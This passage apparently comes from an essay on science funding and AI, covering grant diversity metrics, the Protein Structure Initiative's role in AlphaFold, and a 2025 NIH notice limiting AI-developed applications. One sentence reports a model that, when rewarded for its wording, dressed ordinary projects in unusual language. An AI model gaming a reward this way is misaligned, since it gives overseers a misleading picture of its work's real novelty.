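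A funder could also track how varied its grants are. The NIH already publishes its spending on several hundred diseases and research areas, which shows the spread of topics but not whether everyone studying a disease is testing the same explanation. Counting the approaches to each problem would be more useful. A funder could also give lower scores to proposals that closely resemble those it has already chosen, as Xu and colleagues' system does. Applicants might then learn to describe ordinary projects in unusual words, as the model did when Li and colleagues rewarded it for its wording.

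Because AI users gather where data are plentiful, funding data collection in other areas could draw them to neglected questions. The NIH's Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2015, sought structures for protein families that had none. Critics complained that it took money from individual laboratories and produced structures few biologists needed. But its results went into the public archive that AlphaFold was later trained on, and AlphaFold has helped biologists study neglected proteins. Bao and colleagues suggest also collecting records of failure, such as replication archives and notebooks of dead ends, so that models can learn what doesn't work.

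The NIH takes the opposite approach and restricts the use of AI. Under its 2025 notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, proposals substantially developed by AI don't count as applicants' original ideas. The notice followed cases of scientists submitting large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round. It also limits each lead investigator to six applications a year, and has been in force since September 2025. If the agency finds AI-developed work after making an award, it can end the grant.

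The limit on the number of proposals is easy to enforce and should reduce the advantage of mass-producing them. The rule on originality is harder to enforce because software can look for AI wording but can't identify where an idea came from. A scientist could take a project from a chatbot and write it up by hand, while another could fall under suspicion for using the chatbot only to polish the write-up of an unusual idea.
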